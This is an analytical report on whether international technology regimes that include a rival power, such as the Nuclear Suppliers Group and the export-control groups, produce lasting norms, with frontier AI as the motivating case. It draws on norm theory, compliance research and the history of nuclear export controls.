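# Do technology regimes that include a rival power produce lasting norms?

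## The question and the tests of a lasting norm

A government that fears a technology can make rules for it with its main rival, with its friends only, or with every state willing to join. The United States and the Soviet Union took the first course in 1963, when they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. About a decade later, both helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states that apply common limits to their nuclear sales. The civil aviation regime began in 1944 without the Soviet Union, which joined only in 1970. The United States and China, as rivals in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), now face the same choice. The older cases offer some evidence on whether rules made with a rival last.

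A regime is a set of rules that states agree on to govern one field, together with any body that runs them. A norm is a shared standard of conduct that states treat as binding, whether or not it is law, and one regime may contain several. A norm is lasting if it still guides conduct, and breaches still draw a response, after a war, a change of government or a shift in power. A rival is a state that another state treats as its main military or technological competitor when they make the regime. The timing matters because rivals change. The Soviet Union, which signed the test ban, no longer exists, and China, which stayed out of that treaty, is now the chief competitor of the United States.

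The word "outsider" covers three positions. Members may bar a state, as any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can by withholding consent. The rules may admit a state but place it in a lesser class, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with parties that had no nuclear weapons when it was drawn up. Or a state may refuse to join, as France and China refused the 1963 test ban. These states have different complaints, and their later conduct means different things. A barred state may object only to its exclusion, not to the norm. A state in a lesser class has accepted the norm on worse terms than others. A state that refused to join has considered the norm and rejected it, so its later compliance needs more explaining.

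The chemical weapons ban and the main nuclear safety agreements are among the best-known precedents, but they are open to practically every state, so they provide little evidence of how exclusion affects a norm. They are still useful for comparison, because if their norms do just as well as those of regimes that exclude some states, exclusion is probably not why norms succeeded in those regimes.

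### How norms gain and lose strength

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the most widely used account of how norms spread. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life into stages. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt the standard. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades" as other states adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy or the good opinion of their peers. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that nobody argues about it. Women's suffrage followed this course. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

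Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative conditions for tipping. It rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and the adopters need to include "critical states", those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. A rival that possesses the technology is nearly always critical in this sense. A regime between rivals therefore starts with the states that are hardest to win over, but it may start with very few states, and the theory gives little guidance when only one condition holds. Under the theory, a norm can also tip without every critical state. The United States refused to join the treaty against anti-personnel land mines, yet the number of states behind the ban roughly doubled between May and December 1997.

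Finnemore and Sikkink's argument may also apply less well to dangerous technologies, because they illustrate it mainly with women's rights and the laws of war, where private campaigners did much of the early work. Rules for a dangerous technology often start as a bargain between governments, and a bargain that suits two great powers may have little appeal to anyone else.

The life-cycle account explains much less about how norms decline. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish disputes over a norm's application, meaning whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there, from disputes over its validity, meaning whether it should bind anyone. They argue that disputes over application are normal and can make a norm clearer, whereas sustained disputes over validity weaken it. Breaches then become common, and other states stop calling them breaches.

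Their two main cases are the responsibility to protect and the ban on commercial whaling. United Nations members adopted the responsibility to protect in 2005. It commits other states to act when a government fails to shield its people from genocide and similar crimes. France's foreign minister invoked it when Myanmar's rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone, and it became clear from the resulting debate that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. States had disputed where the norm applied but had not challenged its core. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, and commercial whaling had ceased by the end of the decade. Unlike the dispute over the responsibility to protect, however, the whaling dispute then moved from the terms of the ban to whether there should be one.

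Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to six norms in *International Norm Disputes*. They found that norms stay robust under disputes over how to apply them, as long as those disputes do not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, whether disputes shifted to the norm's validity depended on how fair states thought the procedures of international institutions were. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the relative power of the challengers mattered. Either factor could trouble a regime that includes a rival, since the rival has the power to mount a challenge and a state in a lesser class has an obvious complaint about fairness.

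*Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) gives an example of the second danger. African objections to the International Criminal Court broke out after it issued a warrant for Sudan's president in 2009, and grew into a challenge to the wider system of international criminal accountability. American challenges to the torture ban during the "war on terror" did not spread this way. Lesch and colleagues attribute the difference partly to hierarchy: the court and the UN Security Council were unresponsive to African criticism, while the human rights bodies kept channels for argument open. It is hard to be sure from only two cases, because a group of states with a shared grievance might have spread its complaint under almost any institution.

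The distinction between application and validity is also harder to draw in practice. Lesch and colleagues accept that an argument about application can conceal a deeper attack on a norm or gradually weaken it. The responsibility to protect looks less encouraging now than it did in 2013. Jarvis (2025), in *Failure through Consensus Building*, describes growing scrutiny of its status and validity as atrocities continue around the world. States can keep endorsing a norm that does little to restrain them, so a test needs to cover what governments do as well as what they say.

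### Five tests

Scholars have not agreed on one measure of a norm's strength. The survey chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations (2025)* notes that assessments vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions. This report uses five tests, drawn from the accounts above and from research on compliance, because together they reveal more about a norm's strength than any one would alone.

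1. Members comply when it costs them. The cost may be a weapon they wanted, a sale they could have made or an inspection they would rather have avoided. Obedience to a rule that forbids only what nobody wants to do is weak evidence.

2. A state that breaks the norm denies the breach or excuses it in the norm's own terms, and it pays a penalty. Finnemore and Sikkink point to American explanations of why land mines were still necessary in South Korea: without a norm against mines, there would have been nothing to explain. But excuses are cheap. The response of other states shows whether they still take the norm seriously.

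3. Outsiders come to follow the norm. The evidence has to identify which outsiders, for the reasons given above, and whether they changed their conduct or merely lacked the means to do otherwise.

4. The norm survives a war or a shift in power. The laws of war show how uneven the results can be. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that in the twentieth century states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, that limits on targeting civilians generally failed, and that rules on prisoners of war worked in some cases and failed in others.

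5. The institution survives. This means the formal machinery: the treaty in force, the secretariat, the regular meetings.

The fifth test is the easiest to apply and therefore the easiest to mistake for the other four. For decades after the Second World War, the International Whaling Commission had a mandate to conserve whales, but it set catch quotas too high and lacked adequate means of enforcing them, and whale stocks declined. The commission kept meeting while the norm of conservation barely operated. A norm can also spread without a dedicated institution. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928, as in regions that had no such body.

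When a regime includes a rival, the survival of its institutions is a less reliable sign that its norms have lasted. Under a consensus rule, any one member can block a decision, so a rival can paralyse a body without leaving it, and the body may go on meeting for years without results. Conversely, a treaty can expire while both sides continue to observe its limits.

Institutions still matter to norms. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that formal rules clarify what counts as a violation and help states coordinate their disapproval, citing the sanctions and inspections imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War. A norm that has lost its institution may therefore last for some time but be hard to defend when a state first seriously violates it.

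### The selection problem

A norm could do well on several of these tests even if the regime did nothing to produce it. States choose which agreements to sign, and rivals may sign only those that require what they would have done anyway. If so, their later compliance does not show that the agreement restrained them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments can choose treaties that are easier to comply with.

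Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, the early nuclear arms agreements between the superpowers were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at roughly their existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed a 50 to 70 per cent increase in nuclear weapons, which fitted the programmes both sides were already considering.

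Deeper agreements are harder to keep because each side gains more by cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. A state will keep its promise only if it expects to lose at least as much from retaliation as it could gain by cheating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the relationship suggests that a high rate of compliance without much enforcement may simply mean that states have avoided ambitious agreements.

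The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of the leading naval powers, was unusually ambitious, and Downs and colleagues count it as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only by comparison with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This reply is persuasive for agreements carried over into the 1990s, but less so for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union itself signed and carried out, although its foreign policy was already changing.

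*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) shows how large the problem can be in a quite different field. Von Stein studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restrictions on current payments abroad, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the rule imposed restrictions in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, against 76 per cent for states that had not. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signing. After adjusting for the unmeasured reasons that lead states to sign, von Stein found that the commitment itself did little to constrain them.

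That result does not carry over directly to arms or technology. The Fund encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before signing, so selection was built into the procedure. Rivals also face a difficulty that a government reforming its own payments system does not, because each may be willing to give up a weapon only if the other does too. The agreement then has a real effect, since it makes possible an exchange that both wanted but neither would have begun alone.

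For any particular regime, the useful evidence is whether governments changed course before or after the agreement, and whether they cancelled anything they had already decided to build or sell. The test of war and shifting power also helps, because these events remove some of the circumstances in which the parties signed. If a state keeps to a limit after its original reasons for accepting it have gone, the case for the regime's influence is stronger, though the state may have found new reasons of its own.

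## How the choice of members shapes the rules

States choose the members of a regime as well as its terms, and each choice limits the other. Admitting a rival changes how much of the technology the rules cover, how strict they can be, which secrets members have to reveal and who can block later changes. The main benefit is wider coverage. Whether that outweighs the drawbacks depends on how much the rival could do outside the regime and how much it would demand to join.

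### Coverage and strictness

A rival that stays outside a regime can build what the members have given up or sell what they refuse to sell. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives the example of an imaginary body that governs trade in cloned human organs, where one practical reason to let more states in is that those left out might evade or undermine the rules. Members may also become less willing to enforce the rules themselves. Downs and colleagues describe poor compliance with the agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions, where governments saw little reason to press their own fishermen to obey rules that other states were likely to ignore.

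Rules are usually less strict when a reluctant state joins. Governments cannot normally force a rival to sign, so they must offer it something in return or settle for rules it will accept. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an environmental agreement among states around that sea. Its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. A smaller group might not have done better, because the states that objected to restrictions could have kept polluting the same water.

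Enforcement gives another reason to keep a group small. Deep agreements need heavier penalties, which are hard to aim at one member of a larger group. Koremenos and colleagues cite Downs and Rocke's argument that if two states in a three-state treaty can punish the third only by suspending the treaty, they lose their cooperation with each other every time it cheats. Downs and colleagues accordingly suggest that a regime might admit only states that will seldom need to break its rules. These members could then set and enforce a stricter standard, which might more than make up for the narrower coverage. Downs and colleagues write that they "do not know" whether states really face this choice.

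The case for a small group also depends on why states break agreements. Downs and colleagues argued against what they call the managerial school, whose members blame most breaches on vague treaties, weak state capacity or unexpected social and economic change. If that school is right, a regime can admit a rival and handle most problems with clearer rules and technical help. If breaches come mainly from self-interest, a rival is a risky member because it may have the most to gain from cheating. Japan's systematic and often secret breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty are some strong evidence for the self-interest view in arms control.

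Koremenos and colleagues expected states to restrict membership more tightly as the temptation to cheat grew. They asked the contributors to a volume of case studies to test this and other predictions. All three cases that addressed this prediction contradicted it, as they report in the concluding article, *Rational Design* (2001). States rarely expel members, so the threat of exclusion does little to enforce the rules. Leaving a state out can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany does little for the Dutch.

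Three cases are a small sample, but the river example fits a rival with a dangerous technology quite well, because the rival is the source of much of the danger. The example also suggests that the rival may ask for payment. An upstream polluter gains nothing by stopping and will avoid any agreement that consists only of penalties, so the downstream states may have to pay it to stop. Two armed rivals are in a better position to bargain, because each threatens the other and can offer some restraint in return.

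### Secrets and vetoes

Koremenos and colleagues note that governments are reluctant to disclose information that could make them more vulnerable. A rival is the state most likely to exploit such information, but also the state whose promises most need checking. An inspection that would be a formality between allies may show a rival where a weapon is kept or how well it works. Members that share intelligence about suspicious buyers would have to decide how much to show the rival.

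One response to this problem is to write rules about things that are easy to observe. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Downs and colleagues cite a finding that compliance with this rule was almost perfect, though they give much of the credit to the penalty: port authorities could detain a ship, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Similarly, the 1972 SALT agreement froze launchers that were large enough for satellites to count, but it did little to restrict improvements in the missiles themselves. Rules that can be checked without exposing many secrets may therefore miss some of the activities that matter most.

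A rival will probably also want a veto. Koremenos and colleagues argue that a state whose participation is vital to an institution can demand more control over it, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. They also expect states to want more power to block decisions when the future is uncertain, because governments worry about being bound to decisions that turn out badly. Two of their case studies supported this prediction about uncertainty. Both reasons apply to a rival in a fast-moving technology. States that are not enemies may demand a veto too. In 1975, for example, the other nuclear suppliers promised France that they would act only by consensus.

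A veto given at the start is hard to take back. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the Security Council because of decisions made in 1944 and 1945, and the states that gained from those decisions have had little reason to reverse them. Some regimes have still managed to loosen a veto. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade regime that began in the 1940s, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Under its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which both the United States and the Soviet Union signed, allowed changes only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years. After that, any of the leading parties could call for a review under majority rule. A rival may accept a temporary veto more readily than no veto, because it can see how the regime works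 before it loses the veto.

### Admitting the rival later

A regime can also change its membership over time, rather than settling at the start whether to include the rival. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) examines the standards for admission and the order and speed in which states enter. In its approach, a small group that wants strict rules starts the regime and admits other states as their preferences move closer to the founders'.

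The order in which states join matters because a reluctant founder can hold out for weak rules, while a latecomer has to decide whether the existing rules are better than staying outside. A latecomer that joins should therefore be less inclined to loosen the rules once it has a vote. Demanding entry conditions help members judge whether an applicant accepts the rules, since a state that meant to ignore them would have less reason to meet those conditions. Easy entry gives members very little evidence of this. Koremenos and colleagues point to the WTO, whose applicants must bring important domestic laws into line with its rules, and to NATO, which sets political and military conditions.

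Forming a regime without a rival and admitting it later works best when members can keep the benefits to themselves. An alliance can refuse to defend an outsider, but nobody can stop an outsider from benefiting from a repaired ozone layer. A rival with its own industry and army may not need much of what the club offers. It may also use the waiting period to build more weapons or find more customers, and then demand better terms because it has become more important. There is no particular reason to expect its preferences to move closer to the founders' while the rivalry continues.

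Adding members may also make a regime less ambitious, even if its founders faced no trade-off between size and strictness. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021) examines this possibility in GATT and the WTO, where members usually decide by consensus, so each new member can object. The risk is greatest when everyone must accept the same limit. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant newcomer need not weaken anyone else's, although members with stricter obligations may then question why they carry more of the burden.

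### Friends before rivals

The theories described so far treat admission mainly as a way to solve a problem. Davis (2025), summarising her book *Discriminatory Clubs* in *Who Joins the Club?*, argues instead that political alignment with powerful states counts for more than technical qualifications, and that governments keep admission rules flexible so that they can favour their friends. She reviewed the charters of 322 international organisations and found that few screen applicants against objective standards of performance. Most rely on vague criteria and the approval of existing members.

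Davis and a co-author assembled her main statistical evidence, which covers 231 organisations with some economic purpose between 1949 and 2014. Security organisations would have been a poor test because a state's alignment and its interest in the subject are nearly the same thing there. They measured alignment by alliances and similarity of voting in the United Nations, and compared its influence with that of trade ties. Using a model that estimates how many membership decisions each explanation fits better, they attributed nearly half to alignment. Davis also finds that friends tend to get in early and on easy terms, while other states wait longer and concede more.

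Institutions tend to admit aligned states, but there are exceptions. Communist Poland joined GATT in 1967, and several close American allies joined the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The estimate also concerns who gets in, and does not directly measure whether the resulting rules were strict or lasting. But it adds to the selection problem, because if governments mostly admit a rival when relations are improving, that improvement could also explain the rival's later compliance. Similarly, a rival may be absent more because of hostility at the time than because anyone judged that the rules would be better without it.

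The three accounts differ on including a rival, though Davis's is a forecast rather than advice. Downs and colleagues would usually keep the rival out or admit it late. Koremenos and colleagues expected a strong temptation to cheat to favour a small group, though their own cases contradicted this, and quarrels over who gains more to favour a large one. Two rivals alone may reject a deal that benefits both if one gains more, but this matters less when other states share in the gains. A regime with both problems cannot solve them through membership alone, so they suggest using membership to address one and a wider range of issues to address the other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, combined a promise to forgo nuclear weapons with access to peaceful nuclear technology. Davis would expect governments to keep a rival out of many regimes even where its participation would make them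 work better.

### An illustration

A simple formula shows how coverage and strictness can pull against each other. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a group of exporters wants to keep a dangerous product from certain buyers, and let

R = s(1 − q)

where s is the strictness agreed, meaning the share of dangerous orders that members refuse, and q is the share of those refused orders that outsiders can fill. R, the restraint achieved, is the share of dangerous orders that nobody fills.

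Without the rival, the members agree on strict rules and refuse 90 of every 100 dangerous orders, so s is 0.9. But outsiders, chiefly the rival, can fill 60 per cent of the refused orders, so q is 0.6. They supply 54 of the 90, which leaves 36 unfilled, and R is 0.36. With the rival inside, the members agree to refuse only 50 orders, but the remaining outsiders can fill a tenth of them. That leaves 45 unfilled, so R is 0.45, higher than under the stricter rules.

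The result depends on how much outsiders can supply. If the other figures stay the same, the smaller group does better once its q falls below 0.5. Members can also work out the most they should concede in negotiations. In this example, they would do equally well without the rival if it bargained s down to 0.4.

The formula omits cheating, time and the rival's own weapons. A rival might sign and then sell in secret. If cheating and outside sales together filled more than 28 per cent of the orders that the larger group had promised to refuse, its advantage would disappear. The answer can also reverse over time. If outsiders could at first fill only 30 per cent of the orders that the smaller group refused, that group would achieve 0.63, well above the larger group's 0.45. But if the rival's industry grew and q rose to 0.6, the smaller group's figure would fall to 0.36. Members that were right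 to begin without the rival might therefore do better to admit it later.

Leaving out the rival's own weapons is more serious. An export agreement could stop nearly every dangerous sale while the rival kept arming itself, and for many governments that would be the greater threat. The formula does little for a test ban or an arms limit, where the main question is what the members themselves will give up.

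### Damage from inside and outside

A rival might join to weaken the rules. It could insist on loose terms, block improvements and use the discussions to learn what the other members know and fear. The others might also relax their own precautions because they thought the agreement had dealt with the problem. The usual reply is that the rival can do as much damage outside the regime, where it has promised nothing and can build or sell what it likes.

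This reply is convincing when the rival is a large producer. Even an obstructive member may keep the rules it has already accepted, and the other members can ask it to explain any violation. The reply is much weaker when the rival can do little on its own, because admitting it adds little coverage and gives it a veto it would not otherwise have. The reply also assumes that a rival will stop at least some of what it was doing before it joined. If it keeps selling in secret and blocks any response, the members are worse off than if they had excluded it.

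A demanding entry requirement offers some protection against sabotage, though a wealthy state may still meet it if it expects to gain enough from sabotaging the regime. The original members can also keep a stricter agreement among themselves inside the wider one. Koremenos and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in trade, where the North American Free Trade Agreement had to conform to GATT's rules. The rival's veto would then apply only to the common minimum. However, the rival could undercut the additional restrictions by filling any order that only the smaller group refused. A rival may also object to a regime whose other members seem to make the important decisions elsewhere. Studies of withdrawal find that states are more likely to leave when their foreign policies differ from those of other members.

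The harm a veto does depends partly on what the rules govern. A ban on a fixed act, such as exploding a nuclear device in the atmosphere, seldom needs amending. A list of banned exports, however, goes out of date whenever a manufacturer finds a substitute, so a member with a veto can weaken the list over time just by blocking additions.

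## Restricting exports: supplier groups with and without the rival

Supplier groups depend on lists of this kind. Their members agree on which goods are dangerous and the conditions for selling them, and each government then applies the list through its own licensing laws. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The four groups that still operate decide by consensus, and their rules have no legal force of their own. The groups differ in whether they have admitted the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China, the main rivals of the Western states that set most of them up.

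| Group | Period | What it covers | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949 to 1994 | Arms and advanced technology bound for communist states | Target | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | Nuclear goods and related dual-use goods | Founder | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | Since 1985 | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | Outside | Outside |
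| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | Missiles, drones and related dual-use goods | Member since 1995 | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Founder | Outside |

### A small, quiet meeting

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had provided heavy water. The reactor came without safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the American records of what followed the test, and Stewart's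 *Finally a functional regime* (2025) tells much of the story from British files.

A group of nuclear exporters already existed. Between 1971 and 1974, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen states met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to settle what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of exporters. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list" of goods that could be exported only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives, accepted IAEA safeguards on them, and imposed the same conditions if it re-exported them.

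The list covered materials and equipment but not technology, such as the design of a plant. France, an important exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and took no part in the committee. Even before the Indian test, American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they thought France would undercut them.

In August 1974 Kissinger decided to bring the main nuclear suppliers together. He did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened many other countries first. His advisers offered him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a larger, well-publicised conference. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement.

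Kissinger and his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part from the start. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one, and it had co-sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States. Their only doubt was whether Moscow would agree to be the only communist government among American allies. Washington could reassure it by calling the first group the "nucleus" of a larger one that might include Soviet allies. The State Department sent its proposals to the embassy in Moscow on 17 October 1974, and by late December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan and France had not yet replied.

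The Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing. It had few nuclear sales to lose, and its dealings already followed the standards the Americans proposed. Its early compliance is therefore weak evidence that the group restrained it, for the reasons Downs and colleagues give. Soviet membership still had some value to the others because it might limit what a growing Soviet industry sold later.

### The price of French membership

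France was much harder to win over than the Soviet Union. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of states that already had nuclear technology, and they expected the others to isolate them at a conference and press them to accept policies they disliked. But the United States needed France because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it, and West Germany was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under safeguards that American officials thought too loose.

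The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. Kissinger put all three in a letter shortly before the suppliers met in London on 25 April 1975. The seven founders were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

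The second assurance left the most worrying deals of the time, France's with Pakistan and West Germany's with Brazil, to bilateral talks. The first had a more lasting effect, which appeared almost at once in the dispute over full-scope safeguards. Under ordinary "project" safeguards, a buyer opens to inspectors only what it has imported and what it makes with those imports, so it can run a separate weapons programme with its own equipment. Full-scope safeguards close that gap by requiring the buyer to accept inspection of every nuclear facility in the country before anyone will sell to it.

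Canada pressed for full-scope safeguards, and the first American proposals had included the substance of the idea. Before the September 1975 meeting, Stewart reports, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more that would go along if France did. France refused because it saw the requirement as a way of imposing the obligations of a treaty it had rejected. British officials explored a narrower scheme that would place safeguards on any plant handling safeguarded material, and later tried another compromise that satisfied nobody. Kissinger would not risk losing France over the question, so the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards.

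The guidelines that the seven settled in November 1975 went further than the Zangger Committee's list, although French officials had predicted "the least common denominator" and George Vest, the American official in charge, had agreed that this was the nature of such activities. The guidelines covered technology as well as equipment, including the know-how for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Buyers had to protect their plants and materials against theft, and suppliers promised "restraint" in selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb. Vest judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

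A stricter agreement without France would probably have lost West Germany and Japan too, and much of the market with them. Members would have refused more orders, but outsiders would have filled more of them. France could demand a veto because of what it could sell and which other suppliers it could keep out of the agreement. Its alliance with the United States did not make it more accommodating.

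### Thirteen years without a full meeting

In 1976 the founders admitted Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, together with East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Switzerland followed, bringing the membership to fifteen. In 1977 the new Carter administration reversed Kissinger's approach and lobbied openly for full-scope safeguards. France and West Germany still objected, and France talked of withdrawing, arguing that the group had done its work. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany were among the members that wanted to keep meeting.

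The United States then moved the argument to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that this had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. At a meeting in September 1977, the group decided to publish its guidelines, partly to answer complaints that it was a secret cartel. The IAEA issued them in February 1978. The full group did not meet again until March 1991.

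Governments kept using the guidelines as a reference during those years, so the norm outlasted the meetings. But governments had no way to extend it. As early as 1976, Britain had information that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses. Certain high-frequency models can also drive gas centrifuges, but the trigger list did not cover them. Britain eventually imposed its own control in 1978, approached five countries that made inverters, and identified six more that might be able to make them, but by then Pakistan had working centrifuges.

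Stewart thinks the group would probably have become a key forum for such cases if it had continued to meet. The British files suggest that this role would have had limits. Britain mainly wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to the Soviet Union, and officials advised caution about any approach that might tempt Moscow to exploit the affair. A government that hesitated to mention a case to Moscow privately might also have hesitated to raise it in a group with Soviet members. The United States similarly worried that inviting Brazil would expose US talks with Brazil to Soviet officials. In both cases the rival's presence hampered intelligence sharing, even though it had not hampered agreement on the rules.

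The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make what it could not import. The members met in Warsaw in 1992 and agreed on a second set of guidelines, covering 67 categories of dual-use goods, and arranged to tell one another when they refused a sale. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply to states without nuclear weapons, seventeen years after France blocked the idea.

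Iraq does not fully explain the change. France had decided in 1991 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed its original objection. The United States, Germany and, in some form, most other members already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies. The 1992 consensus largely recorded a norm that governments had adopted separately. However, British officials noted at the time that national terms had varied and that their application had been "patchy", and the group's common public rule made it easier to identify a sale that broke it.

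### India, Pakistan and the exceptions

Full-scope safeguards mattered most for India and Pakistan, which had nuclear industries, had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open all their plants to inspection. Refusing to supply them meant giving up business. The rule still let suppliers honour contracts made on or before 3 April 1992 and supply what an existing plant needed to run safely. Nonproarchive's *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349* records that when members discussed the old contracts at Lucerne in 1993, Russia and Germany disagreed about setting an end date, and the meeting settled for "best endeavours". Russia later sold India nuclear fuel, citing safety.

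China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), China had been issuing regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports since the 1990s, so it had adopted much of the group's practice before joining. Downs and colleagues recommend roughly this sequence for a late entrant. China joined on the group's existing terms, which require a new member to accept both sets of guidelines in full.

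Four years later the United States asked the group to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a chronology by an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand as the members with the strongest doubts. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after India restated its moratorium on nuclear tests. The exemption, set out in the group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), allows members to sell India listed goods for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, but India's military plants stayed closed to inspectors.

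The group thus exempted India from its central rule at the request of the United States, its founder, even though India's nuclear explosion had led to the group's creation. Any of the three doubtful members could have blocked the exemption, since the consensus rule gave them the same veto that France had used in the 1970s, but none did. A veto may be of little use to a small state when its most powerful partner wants something badly, so the consensus rule protects the interests of large members more reliably than it protects a norm.

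China has made its own exception for Pakistan. It has defended reactor sales there as part of cooperation agreed before it joined the group. France obtained a similar allowance in 1975. In 2010 the possible sale of two more reactors was not on the agenda of the group's annual meeting. In 2013 the United States and India objected that selling another two would violate the group's norms. China later built two large reactors near Karachi.

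India and Pakistan both sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. At the Seoul meeting that June, China led several members in opposing India's entry. China said in January 2019 that India would first have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has always refused to do. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*, published in February 2026, still identifies China as the main barrier. India was still collecting statements of support from individual members in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

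China appeals to the norm in its position on India but weakens it by selling to Pakistan. Both policies also suit a government that is close to Pakistan and competes with India, so they give little evidence of how strongly China holds the norm. The practical loss to India is modest because the 2008 exception already lets it buy. India mainly lacks a say in the rules and the standing of a member.

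### Groups that left the rival out

By contrast, the United States and its allies set up COCOM in 1949 to keep arms and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China, so admitting those rivals would have defeated its purpose. It was stricter than any of the groups that followed. Stewart notes that each member could veto the others' exports, which is one reason French officials said in 1975 that they did not want anything like it for nuclear trade.

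The best-known breach came from inside the alliance. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controls. The exporters misdescribed the equipment to obtain licences. After the sales became public in 1987, Japan prosecuted company officials and tightened its export law, and the US Congress barred imports from both suppliers for several years. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, since its submarines had already begun to get quieter. The case shows that COCOM's members took breaches seriously, but also that the penalty depended on US willingness to punish companies from allied countries.

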